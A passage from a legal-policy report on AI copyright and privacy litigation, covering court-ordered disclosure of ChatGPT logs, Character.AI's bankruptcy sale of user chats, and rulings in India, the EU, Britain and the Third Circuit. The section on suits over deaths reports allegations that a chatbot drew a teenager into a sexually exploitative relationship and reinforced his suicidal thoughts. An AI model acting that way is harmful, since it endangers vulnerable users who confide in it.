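The rule is less rigid in practice. Judges often let news organisations intervene for the limited purpose of asking to unseal documents, and a lawyer for Hunt could have cited those cases and attached a pleading. Caution is still sensible, since a court that admitted one ChatGPT user would have had trouble refusing many others.

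The order to preserve newly deleted logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the publishers and OpenAI that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and continue preserving logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified. No user took part in negotiating these terms.

### OpenAI as its users' advocate

While discussing Hunt's lateness, Wang remarked that nobody had suggested OpenAI was incapable of litigating the issue itself. She did not formally rule that OpenAI adequately represented its users, but her remark fairly summarizes why a judge might feel little need to hear from them.

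This view has considerable merit. OpenAI wanted the order lifted as much as Hunt did, and it had expert lawyers and sworn statements from its engineers. It raised privacy concerns at every stage, in far more detail than a two-page motion could.

But OpenAI could not be expected to argue that it owed Hunt anything, since it would have breached any contractual right he had to deletion. A user might also have asked why OpenAI stores ordinary chats indefinitely, a question the company had no reason to raise.

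OpenAI could also trade its users' privacy for other things it wanted. The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, and later asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered to create a sample of up to 20 million that the parties could search for relevant material, and the publishers eventually accepted. The agreement kept many users' chats out of the sample, but users whose chats were included had no chance to refuse.

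OpenAI's position on private chats also depended on whose they were. It was trying to obtain the Times's records of its staff using OpenAI's models, because it thought they would undermine the paper's claim that the technology harms journalism. Wang had refused to order the Times to hand them over. OpenAI then complained that she had protected private information in the Times's chats but not the same kind of information in the chats of people who were not in the case. The complaint is strong, although the Times had argued that reporters' privilege covered some of its records, and most ChatGPT users could not claim that privilege. The Times could also make this argument itself because it was a party.

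### Twenty million chats

In October 2025 the publishers asked for the whole sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI had expected to search it and hand over only the conversations that matched the publishers' articles. On 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details.

Wang relied partly on a California case in which music publishers had obtained a sample of five million records from Anthropic. OpenAI (2025) objected in December that Anthropic had volunteered the whole sample, so the California judge had never weighed the privacy of Anthropic's users. If so, Anthropic's concession was used as an argument against OpenAI's users. The California order did not bind Wang, and neither company's users had been heard in either court.

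OpenAI also stressed that few of the chats concerned the publishers. The publishers and their expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were particularly relevant to their claims, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI proposed to find these with search terms and describe the rest statistically, without revealing what people had written. It argued that de-identification was no substitute, because a chat about someone's finances or immigration status is just as private without their name and telephone number.

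Wang refused to reconsider in early December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). She accepted that the privacy concerns were sincere but thought the other chats also mattered, because OpenAI's defence depended partly on showing that people mostly use ChatGPT for things other than copying articles. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards she considered sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting how the publishers could use the material.

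The judge was also sceptical of OpenAI's conduct. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*, she wondered why the company had spent time and money de-identifying the full sample if it had never meant to hand all of it over. This is another weakness of relying on a party to speak for absent people, because a judge who suspects the company's motives may discount its privacy argument too, even though the users did nothing to cause the suspicion.

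On 5 January 2026 Stein upheld the order, reviewing it only for clear error and finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

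Hunt's prediction was partly right. Less than five months after calling it unsupported, Wang ordered OpenAI to disclose 20 million user chats. But those chats dated from December 2022 to November 2024, so they did not come from the deleted chats that her first order had saved.

### Suits over deaths

Other lawsuits, about what chatbots do to their users, have led companies to change their products for everyone. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The company's service, Character.AI, lets people talk to invented characters. According to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026), her complaint alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

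The company argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, then filed an amicus brief supporting the company's request for an immediate appeal. Users who wanted to keep talking to chatbots were therefore represented mainly by a company trying to avoid paying damages.

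In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT. About a month later, before any judge had ruled on their claims, OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let a parent link accounts, limit a teenager's hours and receive an alert if the company detects signs of acute distress. It also said it would estimate users' ages and treat anyone it was unsure about as a minor, so some adults would have to prove their age, perhaps with an identity document, to get the full service back.

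Character.AI went further, announcing on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 from late November, a step it described as more conservative than its competitors' (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). In a later suit against the company, the Kentucky Attorney General objected that under-18s could still use other features, such as one for making interactive stories.

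The companies made these decisions themselves, but under simultaneous pressure from bereaved parents, regulators, journalists and legislators, so the effect of the lawsuits alone is impossible to isolate. In January 2026 Character.AI settled five suits alleging that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides, according to Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026). Garcia's case was among those settled, and the court dismissed it in October. No appeals court will now use it to decide whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, or whether a chatbot is a product whose maker is liable for a defective design.

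Garcia and the Raines shared interests with other families whose children were at risk. Teenagers who used Character.AI without coming to harm, and might have preferred a time limit to a ban, had no similar advocate. The company had argued for access while defending a suit, but it had no reason to continue once access looked too dangerous for the business.

Two parents, Garcia and Matthew Raine, also testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. The next month, California enacted a law on companion chatbots. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to regularly remind children that they are talking to a machine. It does not stop children from using the service, so it is milder than the rule Character.AI adopted for itself a few weeks later. Teenagers cannot vote, so they had little direct influence on the law either.

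In December 2025 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others to demand better safeguards, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). An attorney general can sue under state consumer law without waiting for an injured person to sue, and can ask for changes that benefit people who have never heard of the case.

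### The sale of Character.AI

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and planned to sell its assets. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that these included the private conversations of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The records also held internet addresses, location data and risk scores that the company had given to some users. Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the chatbot told people who asked that their conversations would not be shared without permission, while the Justice Department called the company's written privacy policy "ambiguous".

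Bankruptcy law does more for absent customers than the rules of civil procedure do. In 2000 Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it, and in 2005 Congress restricted such sales. A bankrupt company whose privacy policy forbids transferring personal data can break that policy in a sale only after a consumer privacy ombudsman has been appointed, the judge has held a hearing, and nobody has shown that the sale would violate other laws. The ombudsman is an independent expert who advises the judge, and Wang had no such adviser in the OpenAI case.

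The ambiguity of Character.AI's policy mattered because the ombudsman requirement applies only when a policy forbids the transfer. The company argued that its policy allowed it. In October the U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, and a coalition of 39 states and the District of Columbia asked for an ombudsman anyway. On 30 October Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not order one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The U.S. Trustee named Lucy Thomson as ombudsman on 18 November.

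By then the company had chosen an opening bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been incorporated the day before and offered $10 million. The deal depended on a court order transferring the chats without users' further consent (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The buyer would not have had to honour requests to delete chats, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (2026).

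A bipartisan group of attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected on 20 November. They argued that state law barred the company from selling users' personal information, especially chats that people had written as minors. They also wanted the judge to exclude any models trained on such data. They cited as precedent a 2022 order, obtained by the Federal Trade Commission, that required WW International and Kurbo, the companies behind a weight-loss app for children, to destroy models built on children's data. Jones argues that deleting the chats alone might not be enough, because a model can retain personal details from its training.

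The company held the auction in early December. Smirks and Pangs won with a bid worth over $32 million, of which $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately won a $20 million licence to some of the technology, which does not include users' chats. The attorneys general had obtained part of what they wanted before Shannon ruled on the sale:

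| Request | Position after the auction |
|---|---|
| An independent privacy adviser | Thomson is in place |
| Rejection of the opening bidder | Shannon approved the bidder, on condition that the company named its backer |
| No sale of children's chats | The company says no under-18 account or its data will transfer |
| No sale of other sensitive chats | Adults' chats go to the buyer |
| No sale of models trained on sensitive data | The models are in the sale |

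*Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The company made the promise about children in its announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It did not credit the attorneys general, but the opening offer had covered minors' chats, and the exclusion came less than two weeks after the attorneys general objected. The exclusion may not cover every child, since a child who gave a false date of birth could still have an adult's account.

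The attorneys general did far better than Hunt. They had lawyers, state laws to enforce and a statute that let the judge consider privacy. But they did not represent everything users cared about. Character.AI had 12 million monthly users worldwide, who typically spent two hours a day on it, and it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The company says the buyer needs the chat histories so that people can keep their accounts and characters. Many adults may want to keep theirs, and they could have lost the service if the sale had been blocked. Users outside the United States could not count on an American attorney general to represent them.

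The states also worried that a new owner could lift Character.AI's limits on minors' access, because the company had adopted them voluntarily, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain the company's safety and privacy standards, and state chatbot laws will apply to it. Shannon is due to consider the sale at a hearing on 7 and 8 December 2026, and could also make specific protections a condition of it.

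## Courts in India, the European Union and Britain, 2023–2026

American judges mostly wait for outsiders to volunteer by filing a brief or asking to join the case. In a suit against OpenAI, a judge in Delhi chose two advisers himself. The European Union's highest court lets governments comment on questions that national judges send it. In Britain, a photo agency's lawsuit over AI training overlapped with a government consultation on the same subject.

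### The Delhi judge's advisers

Asian News International (ANI), a news agency, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024. It complained that OpenAI had stored ANI's reports to train ChatGPT and was using them to answer users' questions. Justice Amit Bansal had to decide whether either practice infringed copyright and whether the Copyright Act excused it. He also had to decide whether an Indian court could hear the case, since OpenAI's servers were in the United States, according to LawChakra.

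Bansal appointed two amici curiae that month, citing the range of issues that new technology raised for "various copyright owners", according to Naik Naik's *Delhi HC Seeks Assistance Of Experts In ANI's Lawsuit* (2024). They were Adarsh Ramanujan, a practising copyright lawyer, and Arul George Scaria, a law professor at the National Law School of India University. Most amici in the American cases had chosen to write and supported one side, but Ramanujan and Scaria had no client. They argued in court, gave the judge notes and earlier judgments, and made closing arguments before he retired to write his decision.

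Scaria and Ramanujan gave the judge conflicting advice. Scaria warned that keeping language models away from publicly available copyrighted material could make misinformation worse (Verma, 2025, *ANI vs. OpenAI*). Ramanujan told the court in March 2025 that storing copyrighted material was infringement (Parasnis, 2025, *ANI vs OpenAI Legal Battle*). The judge therefore heard a serious argument on each side from someone neither company was paying, but still had to choose between them.

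Many other organisations asked to intervene because the case might set a precedent, according to CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*. Under the American committee's working draft on appeals, that would not be a valid reason for joining a case. The Digital News Publishers Association, the music labels' trade body and a start-up, Flux Labs AI, all applied. In an order of November 2025, the Delhi High Court (2025) listed lawyers for the Federation of Indian Publishers and for IGAP, a policy group, as appearing for intervenors, and recorded that two senior lawyers for another intervenor had finished their arguments. Hearing so many people took time, and Bansal ruled 20 months after ANI sued.

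On 24 July 2026 the judge refused to order OpenAI to stop using ANI's work while the suit continued. In his view, storing the articles was lawful (Prasad 2026, *OpenAI's Act Of Storing ANI's Works Does Not Amount To Copyright Infringement*). He treated training as "fair dealing", the Indian exception for certain uses of copyrighted work (Kishor 2026, *OpenAI can use copyrighted content to train ChatGPT*). This was the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright (Srinivas and Vinu 2026, *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*).

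Bansal also considered people who were not in court. He thought an order against ChatGPT would hurt its millions of users and the development of language models in India. He also thought developers could not afford to train models if they needed licences from many owners. Thyagarajan notes in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that this conflicted with a government paper.

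The government had published that paper in December 2025, while the case was continuing. It proposed a mandatory licence that would let developers train on any work they had lawfully obtained, with no right for owners to refuse. Developers would pay a central body, which would pass the money to owners through collecting societies, as the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains in its survey of other countries. Public comments closed on 6 February 2026.

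The proposal resembles the licence that Congress gave piano-roll makers in 1909. It would address part of Bansal's objection, since a developer would deal with one body instead of thousands of owners. Developers would still have to pay, so a small Indian developer is better off under his ruling, but the licence would benefit news agencies and authors by paying them something.

ANI has appealed the ruling, and in September the High Court asked OpenAI to respond, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). ANI argues that Bansal in effect applied American fair use, which can cover any purpose, whereas Indian fair dealing covers only the purposes listed in the statute. Developers can rely on the ruling for now, but it may not survive the appeal, and it was a provisional view in a case that has not gone to trial.

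### A question from Budapest

A judge in any of the EU's 27 member states who is unsure what an EU law means can pause a case and send questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, a step called a preliminary reference. The Court interprets the law, the national judge applies that interpretation to the facts, and courts across the EU follow it in later cases.

The procedure lets every member state and the European Commission submit observations, whether or not they have a stake in the dispute. The parties to the national case may also do so. A private organisation cannot, unless the national court has already admitted it to the case.

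Like Company, which runs several Hungarian news sites, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. When somebody asks Gemini about the news, it can search the web and write an answer from the articles it finds, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Like Company alleged that Google had used its articles to train Gemini, and that the chatbot had reproduced them in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. The company relied on a right that EU law gives press publishers over the "online use" of their publications. In April 2025 a court in Budapest sent four questions to the EU's Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

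A European start-up or an association of journalists could have had a say only by noticing a small publisher's suit in Hungary and joining it there. Outsiders who missed that chance could only publish their views. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars that takes no money from interested companies, called the reference "factually murky" and asked the judges to be cautious. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warned that a rash decision could leave Europe paying foreign multinationals for AI services without solving the problems of creators' consent and pay. Andres Guadamuz, a law lecturer at the University of Sussex, followed the hearing and objected to some of the questions from the bench. He had no right to speak in court, so he published his objections in an article, *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* (2026).

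The Commission and several governments argued at the hearing, according to Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller represents Google in landmark AI copyright case before CJEU*. Governments can speak for a wide range of people, including those who would never hire a lawyer. They also choose which interests to put first, and a company that disagrees with its own government's position has no separate chance to be heard.

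In important cases, an advocate general, who is a member of the Court but does not vote on the judgment, publishes an opinion before the judges decide. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he did not regard training as an online use of a press publication.

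He thought the Court should not decide the question of training, but he discussed it in case the judges disagreed. In his view, training involved copying, but he saw no conflict with the normal sale or licensing of the works that would justify reading the EU's exception for text and data mining more narrowly. His opinion is encouraging for developers, although it is advice to the Court.

He was more favourable to publishers on the chatbot's answers. According to the summary in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), a company could break the law by giving an answer that lets people skip the article, or by getting past a paywall to fetch it. Anyone may still repeat the facts in a news story.

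Much of this depends on how the news market works, which is hard to learn from one publisher's suit. Thibault Schrepel, who writes on competition law, counted 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers can bargain over the use of their articles. According to Schrepel's *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), no competition authority has found that they can. These assumptions concern social facts in Horowitz's sense. The Commission, which enforces EU competition law, took part in the hearing, so the procedure at least gave it a chance to supply such facts.

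The opinion does not bind the judges, who had not ruled when EconoTimes' *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026) reported it. It may still change behaviour before the judges rule. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* described it as a signal that developers should stop their systems from reproducing news articles.

### Getty Images in the High Court

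Getty Images sued Stability AI in London in 2023, alongside its American suit. One claimant, the photographer Thomas Barwick's company, hoped to represent the many other photographers whose pictures Getty licenses. In January 2025 the judge, Joanna Smith, refused to let the company represent them, so they kept their own claims but were not part of the case.

Getty claimed that training the image generator Stable Diffusion on its pictures broke British copyright law, but dropped the claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped its copyright claim over the images the software produced. Lawyers and ministers had hoped for a ruling on training, but the judge, Joanna Smith, wrote that she "can only determine the issues that arise on the (diminished) case", according to Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry*.

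The main remaining question was whether the finished model was itself an "infringing copy", which it is unlawful to import into Britain or deal in knowingly. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided on 4 November 2025, Smith held that it was not, because the model had never contained or stored copies of the pictures. Getty won only a limited point about trade marks. According to *Sidley Discusses the UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* (Gringras and Righini, 2025), AI companies that train their models abroad "face little legal threat" in Britain until an appeal changes the law.

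Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December. She thought its argument had a real prospect of success and that the meaning of "infringing copy" could matter for software in general, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that she also had the court's order record that she had not decided the claim about training. This sensibly stops people from citing the case as if she had, and the question would remain open even if Getty won on appeal.

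By then Getty and Stability AI had each spent more than £7 million, according to Hersey's *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (2025). A photographer or a small software company could not have paid for a test case on that scale. The appeal is still pending, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*.

### The British consultation

The British government held a public consultation from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 on copying protected works to train AI, the issue Getty later dropped from its lawsuit. At present, a commercial developer generally needs permission to copy protected works for training in Britain. The government preferred a new exception that would allow the copying unless the owner opted out. The alternatives were no change, a licence requirement in every case, or an exception with no opt-out.

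It received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through an online survey and 1,410 by email. Most came from copyright owners and the creative industries, including many individuals. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the preferences of those who used the survey:

| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| Require licences in all cases | 88% |
| No change | 7% |
| Exception with an opt-out (the government's preference) | 3% |
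| Exception without an opt-out | 0.5% |

The other 1.5% chose none of them. The percentages do not measure public opinion, because people chose whether to respond, and more than 3,000 responses used template letters or answers that campaigners had distributed. Most technology companies that responded wanted one of the two exceptions. The government acknowledged that the AI users who responded might not reflect all the sectors that use the technology, including start-ups that adapt existing models, which it thought was a common kind of AI development in Britain.

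About eighty officials read the responses without using AI. Ministers also met people from the creative and AI industries and set up working groups with more than 50 members. Meanwhile, the House of Lords and House of Commons argued over whether to add protections for copyright owners to a data bill. As a compromise, the government promised a report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026).

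In that report the government abandoned its preference for the opt-out exception, citing strong opposition, a lack of good evidence and the speed of change in other countries. It proposed to gather more evidence and decided not to change the law on training until it was confident that reform would help both the economy and creators.

The lawsuit settled more law than the consultation, although it involved far fewer people. For now, a company that trains a model abroad and offers it in Britain does not infringe copyright merely by importing it. The consultation changed no rule, but it stopped a change that would have affected almost every British author, photographer and developer. A government can return to the question at any time, whereas a court needs another claimant who has evidence of training in Britain and several million pounds to spend on the case.

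### Comparing the three countries' approaches

| | People heard besides the parties | Stage reached | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANI v. OpenAI | Two court-appointed amici and several intervenors | Provisional ruling, 24 July 2026, under appeal | Training on news is lawful in India for now |
| Like Company v. Google | The Commission and several governments | Opinion, 3 November 2026, no judgment yet | No binding change |
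| Getty v. Stability AI | Mainly the parties' own witnesses | Judgment, 4 November 2025, under appeal | A model trained abroad is not an infringing copy |
| British consultation | 11,520 respondents and the working groups | Report, 18 March 2026 | No change in the law |

The Delhi judge heard from a wider range of outsiders than the other two courts did and gave the most direct answer on training. His procedure shouldn't be credited for that answer, because ANI kept its training claim and Getty dropped its own. The three courts also applied different laws, and two decisions could still change on appeal. The cases show that a court can seek outside advice without losing control of a lawsuit, but not that the advice led to a better rule.

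The location of training complicated all three cases. Bansal had to consider whether he could rule on servers in the United States, Szpunar discussed whether EU law reaches training outside the Union, and Getty lost its main claim because the training had happened abroad. American rulings therefore affect British and Indian writers too. The British government counted more than 70 American copyright cases over AI and expected their results to affect Britain and other countries. A British novelist could respond to the government's consultation, but has no comparable way to be heard by the American judges who decide whether training in the United States is fair use.

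## The first appeal ruling on AI training and the weight of precedent, 2025–2026

Only one American appeals court has ruled on whether a company may train AI on copyrighted work without permission. The case concerned a legal search tool that generated no text of its own and that its maker, Ross Intelligence, had shut down in 2021. Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling applies to chatbots, so the case is a good test of precedent lock-in.

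### How Ross trained its search tool

Nobody owns the copyright in American judicial opinions, but they are long, and lawyers need help finding the passage that answers a question. Thomson Reuters sells that help through Westlaw. Its editors write headnotes, which summarise the points of law in an opinion, and try to keep each under 800 characters. Each headnote links to the passage it summarises. An index called the Key Number System sorts the headnotes by topic.

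Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering an IBM competition. They wanted to let lawyers type a question in ordinary English and get the relevant passages from about ten million opinions. Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, so Ross hired LegalEase Solutions to prepare the training material.

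In the appeals court's opinion, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves described how LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos (Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*). Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, each labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. Thousands of the questions came from Westlaw headnotes. For example, a headnote stating when a landlord must return a deposit could become a question asking when a landlord must do so. The "great" answer was usually the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

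Ross's program learned from these examples how a good answer relates to a question. Its customers saw only extracts from public opinions, but Ross had benefited from the editors' wording and their judgement about which passage mattered. It also advertised the tool as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched.

### The trial judge's change of mind

Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in Delaware in May 2020. Stephanos Bibas, a Third Circuit judge temporarily acting as the trial judge, refused in September 2023 to decide the main issues before trial. According to Morrison Foerster's *Reuters v. ROSS*, he thought the training was transformative if the program had only studied language patterns in the headnotes to learn how to produce quotations from opinions. A jury would have to decide whether it had.

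The law firm noted that this wording was consistent with treating the training as fair use. A small developer could reasonably have found the ruling encouraging. The firm's headline also wrongly called Ross's tool a generative model, so careful readers were already applying the case beyond its facts.

Two days before the trial was due to start in August 2024, Bibas postponed it and invited both sides to argue for summary judgment again. Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025) reported that he had reread the material and decided that his earlier ruling "had not gone far enough". In February 2025 he remarked that "a wise man knows when he is wrong", according to the ABA Journal, and ruled for Thomson Reuters on nearly every issue.

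Much of the new ruling depended on comparing texts. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording closely resembled the memo questions but differed from the underlying opinions. Bibas checked them and found that no reasonable jury could doubt the copying of 2,243 of them. He held that the headnotes were original because an editor chooses what to leave out of an opinion, much as a sculptor chooses what to cut from a block of marble.

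He found that the second and third fair use factors favored Ross, since headnotes are not very creative and Ross's customers never saw them. But he gave most weight to the effect on the market, and Ross had built a competitor. He considered a possible market for AI training data as well as the market for legal research, because Ross had not shown that no market for training data existed, as Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor* explains. He distinguished *Google v. Oracle*, where copying computer code had been necessary to reach the ideas in it, because the same was not true of headnotes. He also noted that "only non-generative AI" was before him, a line quoted in JD Supra's *What Thomson Reuters v. Ross Does and Doesn’t Say About Fair Use*.

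Bibas could change his mind because a federal judge may revise most rulings until the case ends. His earlier ruling stood for seventeen months but bound nobody outside the suit. An appeals ruling is much harder to change, and this one came earlier in the case than usual. Parties usually cannot appeal until final judgment, but a trial judge can certify an important and debatable legal question for immediate review. Bibas did so at both sides' request, and the Third Circuit accepted the appeal in June 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *Amici Back AI Company’s Third Circuit Appeal of Summary Judgment* (2025).

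The early appeal probably saved years, but it came before any trial. The justices in *Google v. Oracle* could draw on testimony about programmers from two jury trials, whereas no Ross customer or rival start-up had testified before a jury about what the tool did for them.

Ross narrowed the appeal further by not disputing that it was responsible for LegalEase's work or that LegalEase had copied headnotes. One of the questions Bibas had certified was whether the Key Number System was original, but Ross never argued the point, so the judges refused to consider it. A new company that wants to sort cases under similar topic numbers therefore still does not know the Third Circuit's view.

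### Who filed briefs

Outsiders filed 22 amicus briefs, ten for Ross in late September 2025 and twelve for Thomson Reuters in November. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI copyright suits, lists them all in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. The blog's author joined one of the briefs for Ross.

| Filers | For Ross | For Thomson Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, trade groups and coalitions | 2 briefs: technology trade groups; newer legal research companies | 8 briefs: film studios, record companies and music publishers, book publishers, news publishers, standards bodies, the owner of LexisNexis, and two coalitions |
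| Non-profit and research groups | 3 briefs: digital-rights and library groups; a group of authors; a technology policy group | 2 briefs: an economic policy centre; an art law centre |
| Scholars and other individuals | 5 briefs, one by five copyright professors | 2 briefs, one by fifteen professors |

The judges received briefs from many outside parties. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025) filed a brief for Ross with two library associations, the Internet Archive and others. *Diverse Amici Support ROSS at the Third Circuit* (Disruptive Competition Project, 2025) lists Samuelson, who had opposed the Google Books settlement, as one of the five professors supporting Ross. On the other side, Universal and Disney, which had sued Sony over the Betamax, filed jointly with Sony's film studio.

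Legal research companies filed on both sides. Relx, which owns LexisNexis and is Westlaw's main rival, supported Thomson Reuters. Relx also sells editorial material written around public opinions, so it gains from a rule that stops newcomers from training on such material. Smaller companies, filing as the Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025), supported Ross and were joined by Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records. Frank (2025), in *Free Law Project and Legal Tech Innovators File Amicus Brief*, wrote that the case would affect whether new research tools could compete and make the law more accessible.

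Ross and these companies wanted the same result, but Ross no longer had a product, so it was in a poor position to describe how a loss would affect firms still in business. The companies' brief could at least draw the judges' attention to those effects. Nobody filed specifically for the lawyers who had used Ross, or for people who cannot afford a lawyer and might have benefited from cheaper research. Ross made the second group's argument itself, telling the court that its use of the headnotes had increased access to justice, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ*.

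Other amici worried about people outside legal publishing. Authors Alliance (2025) warned that Bibas's reasoning could threaten artists who sketch famous paintings to study them and researchers who copy documents to extract facts. One brief objected that the trial judge had relied on an everyday idea of "generative" AI that misdescribes how the technology works. If so, the line between Ross's tool and a chatbot is less clear than both courts assumed.

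In March 2026 Ross also told the judges that the government relies heavily on AI models, so finding AI training to be fair use was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). Ross later pointed to a Justice Department statement about AI, which Thomson Reuters said did not support Ross (Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*). The department did not file a brief in the appeal.

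### An "ordinary copyright case"

Three judges heard the appeal on 11 June 2026. They spent much of the argument on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative (Ritti and Whitford, 2026, *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*). On 29 September they ruled for Thomson Reuters.

Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the case was "no more than an ordinary copyright case", though she accepted that Ross's framing made it appear to be about the future of AI legal technology. New technologies often produce copyright disputes, and her court regularly applies established principles to them. The court had to decide whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use was fair.

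She held that the headnotes were original because the editors had to decide which point each would cover, what facts and reasoning to include, and how to state it accurately and briefly. She found Ross's use unfair because it aimed to compete directly and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. She described the training as an "intermediate step" for the benefit of Ross's research platform and called the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

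That reasoning partly addresses the amici's concerns. An artist who sketches a painting to learn from it, or a researcher who extracts facts from documents, is usually not building a rival to the source, so neither has much to fear from a holding based on direct competition. A university group that trains a search tool on a commercial database and offers it to the public has more reason to worry, even if the group charges nothing, because users might cancel their subscriptions to the database.

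By calling the case ordinary, the judges avoided announcing a rule for an entire industry on the basis of one closed start-up, which is roughly what Schauer would have advised. But this also gave them less reason to dwell on the people outside the case whom the amici were worried about, such as the customers of other small research companies.

The opinion does not rule on generative AI. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's tool created no new expression and only returned passages from existing opinions. Before the argument, *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) had also pointed out that legal summaries are less creative than novels or journalism, and that Ross competed more directly with Westlaw than a chatbot does with most of the works in its training data. *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying* (Hughes, 2025) reported that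 Thomson Reuters had told the judges its dispute differed from others over AI training.

### Two readings of the ruling

Copyright owners nevertheless saw the decision as useful against chatbot makers. Madigan (2026) gave the Copyright Alliance's view nine days after the decision in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The best argument for this reading is that the Third Circuit treated training as an intermediate step and focused on the resulting product, whereas Chhabria and Alsup had found the training itself highly transformative. A judge who does the same with a chatbot would ask whether people use it in place of newspapers or novels.

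It is much harder to show that a chatbot competes with the works it was trained on. Ross's tool did one thing, which Westlaw also did, and the evidence of its purpose was undisputed. People use a general-purpose model to write code, translate letters and plan meals as well as to read about the news. The ruling therefore gives owners a useful way to frame their argument, but they would still have to show which of those uses compete with their work.

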